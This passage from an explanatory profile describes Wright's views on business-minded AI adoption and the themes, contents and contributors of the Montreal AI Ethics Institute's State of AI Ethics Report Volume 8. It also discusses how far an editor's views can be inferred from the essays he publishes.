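Wright gives the example of the clothing brand Aerie, which pledged not to use AI-generated models in its advertising. Aerie had long promised customers that it would not retouch photographs of its models, and generated bodies would have undermined that promise. Wright doesn't expect every agency to do the same, and he recommends AI for research, brainstorming, routine document review and meeting notes.

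Nearly all of this appeals to self-interest. Careless adoption costs money, creates legal risk and makes staff unhappy, so a sensible company will avoid it. That was probably the right way to address a room of agency heads, but it leaves out the hardest cases. The lone ethicist in his Volume 6 introduction might have to object to a profitable project. Klarna and Duolingo changed course after their plans went badly. If Klarna's customers had put up with the machines, the cost argument would have given the company no reason to keep its human agents, whatever the staff lost.

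### Volume 8: power, fracture, resistance

The day before Wright's column appeared, the institute invited contributions to the next report. Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8 (2026)* (2026) explains the three words of the title: power over AI is becoming more concentrated, the frameworks meant to govern it are weakening, and workers, artists and communities are finding new ways to resist. Volume 8 would examine the conditions that make people respond to AI, after Volume 7 had covered how they respond.

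The call describes AI as a bargain in which people give up effort and some decisions in return for convenience. Each exchange may be reasonable, but together they can make people lose the habit of deliberating and the ability to find out how an institution reached a decision. The danger lies in "ordinariness", when a system becomes so useful and familiar that nobody notices the terms any more. For example, someone refused a benefit by software may find that no official can explain the refusal, because they have all come to rely on the same software. The call is unsigned, so these are the institute's views, and it is unknown how much of the wording is Wright's.

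Volume 8 came out on 10 November 2026, with Butalid and Wright as its only editors. It has 91 contributors, over 50% more than Volume 7. AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026) outlines the volume's six parts.

| Part | Subjects of its chapters |
|---|---|
| Participation, sovereignty and practice | Public participation; national control of computing; governance frameworks |
| Surveillance, warfare and oversight | State surveillance; military AI; outdated oversight |
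| Labour and infrastructure | Workers' bargaining over AI; data centres and the communities near them |
| Care, classrooms and creative work | Triage, companions and robots; education; the arts |
| Agents, bodies and open models | AI agents; biometrics and health data; open models |
| Literacy, coalitions and government | AI literacy; civil society; government use of AI |

The contents changed a good deal between May and November. The draft outline opened with "The Governance Vacuum", a chapter on international frameworks that had failed to appear, and included a later chapter called "Oil, War, and the AI Economy". The finished report's first part begins with assemblies and other forms of public participation, and its chapter on infrastructure covers data centres together with communities. The emphasis moved from what had gone wrong towards what people were doing about it, making Volume 8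 more like Volume 7 than the call had implied. The editors had invited contributors to alter the outline, which may explain the changes.

Canadian institutions still supply a large share of the contributors. More contributors come from Africa than in the early volumes, including three from the University of Pretoria, one of whom sits on the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

*State of AI Ethics Report Volume 8* (Butalid and Wright, 2026) lists Wright as a contributor. The list gives names and affiliations but no titles, so it does not show what he wrote or argued.

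The other essays don't show his opinions either. According to the disclaimer in both volumes, the views belong to the individual contributors and do not necessarily reflect the institute's position. The disclaimer doesn't mention the editors separately, but the same reasoning applies to them, since an editor can decide that a piece is worth publishing and help its author make the case clearly while thinking the author is wrong. The recommended citations also credit each essay to its writer and only the collection to the editors.

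The contributors don't all agree. In Volume 7, Ganapini wants to end the antagonism between innovation and ethics, and argues that companies will earn more from AI that expands human abilities. In the same volume, Butalid treats AI governance as a contest over who holds power. Wright could publish both without choosing between them. His choice of subjects is better evidence of what he thinks is important than the contributors' views are, although he shared that choice with his co-editors. The outline for Volume 8 included a proposed essay on the fate of AI safety institutes, but there is no known signed statement by Wright on AI safety, alignment or catastrophic risk.
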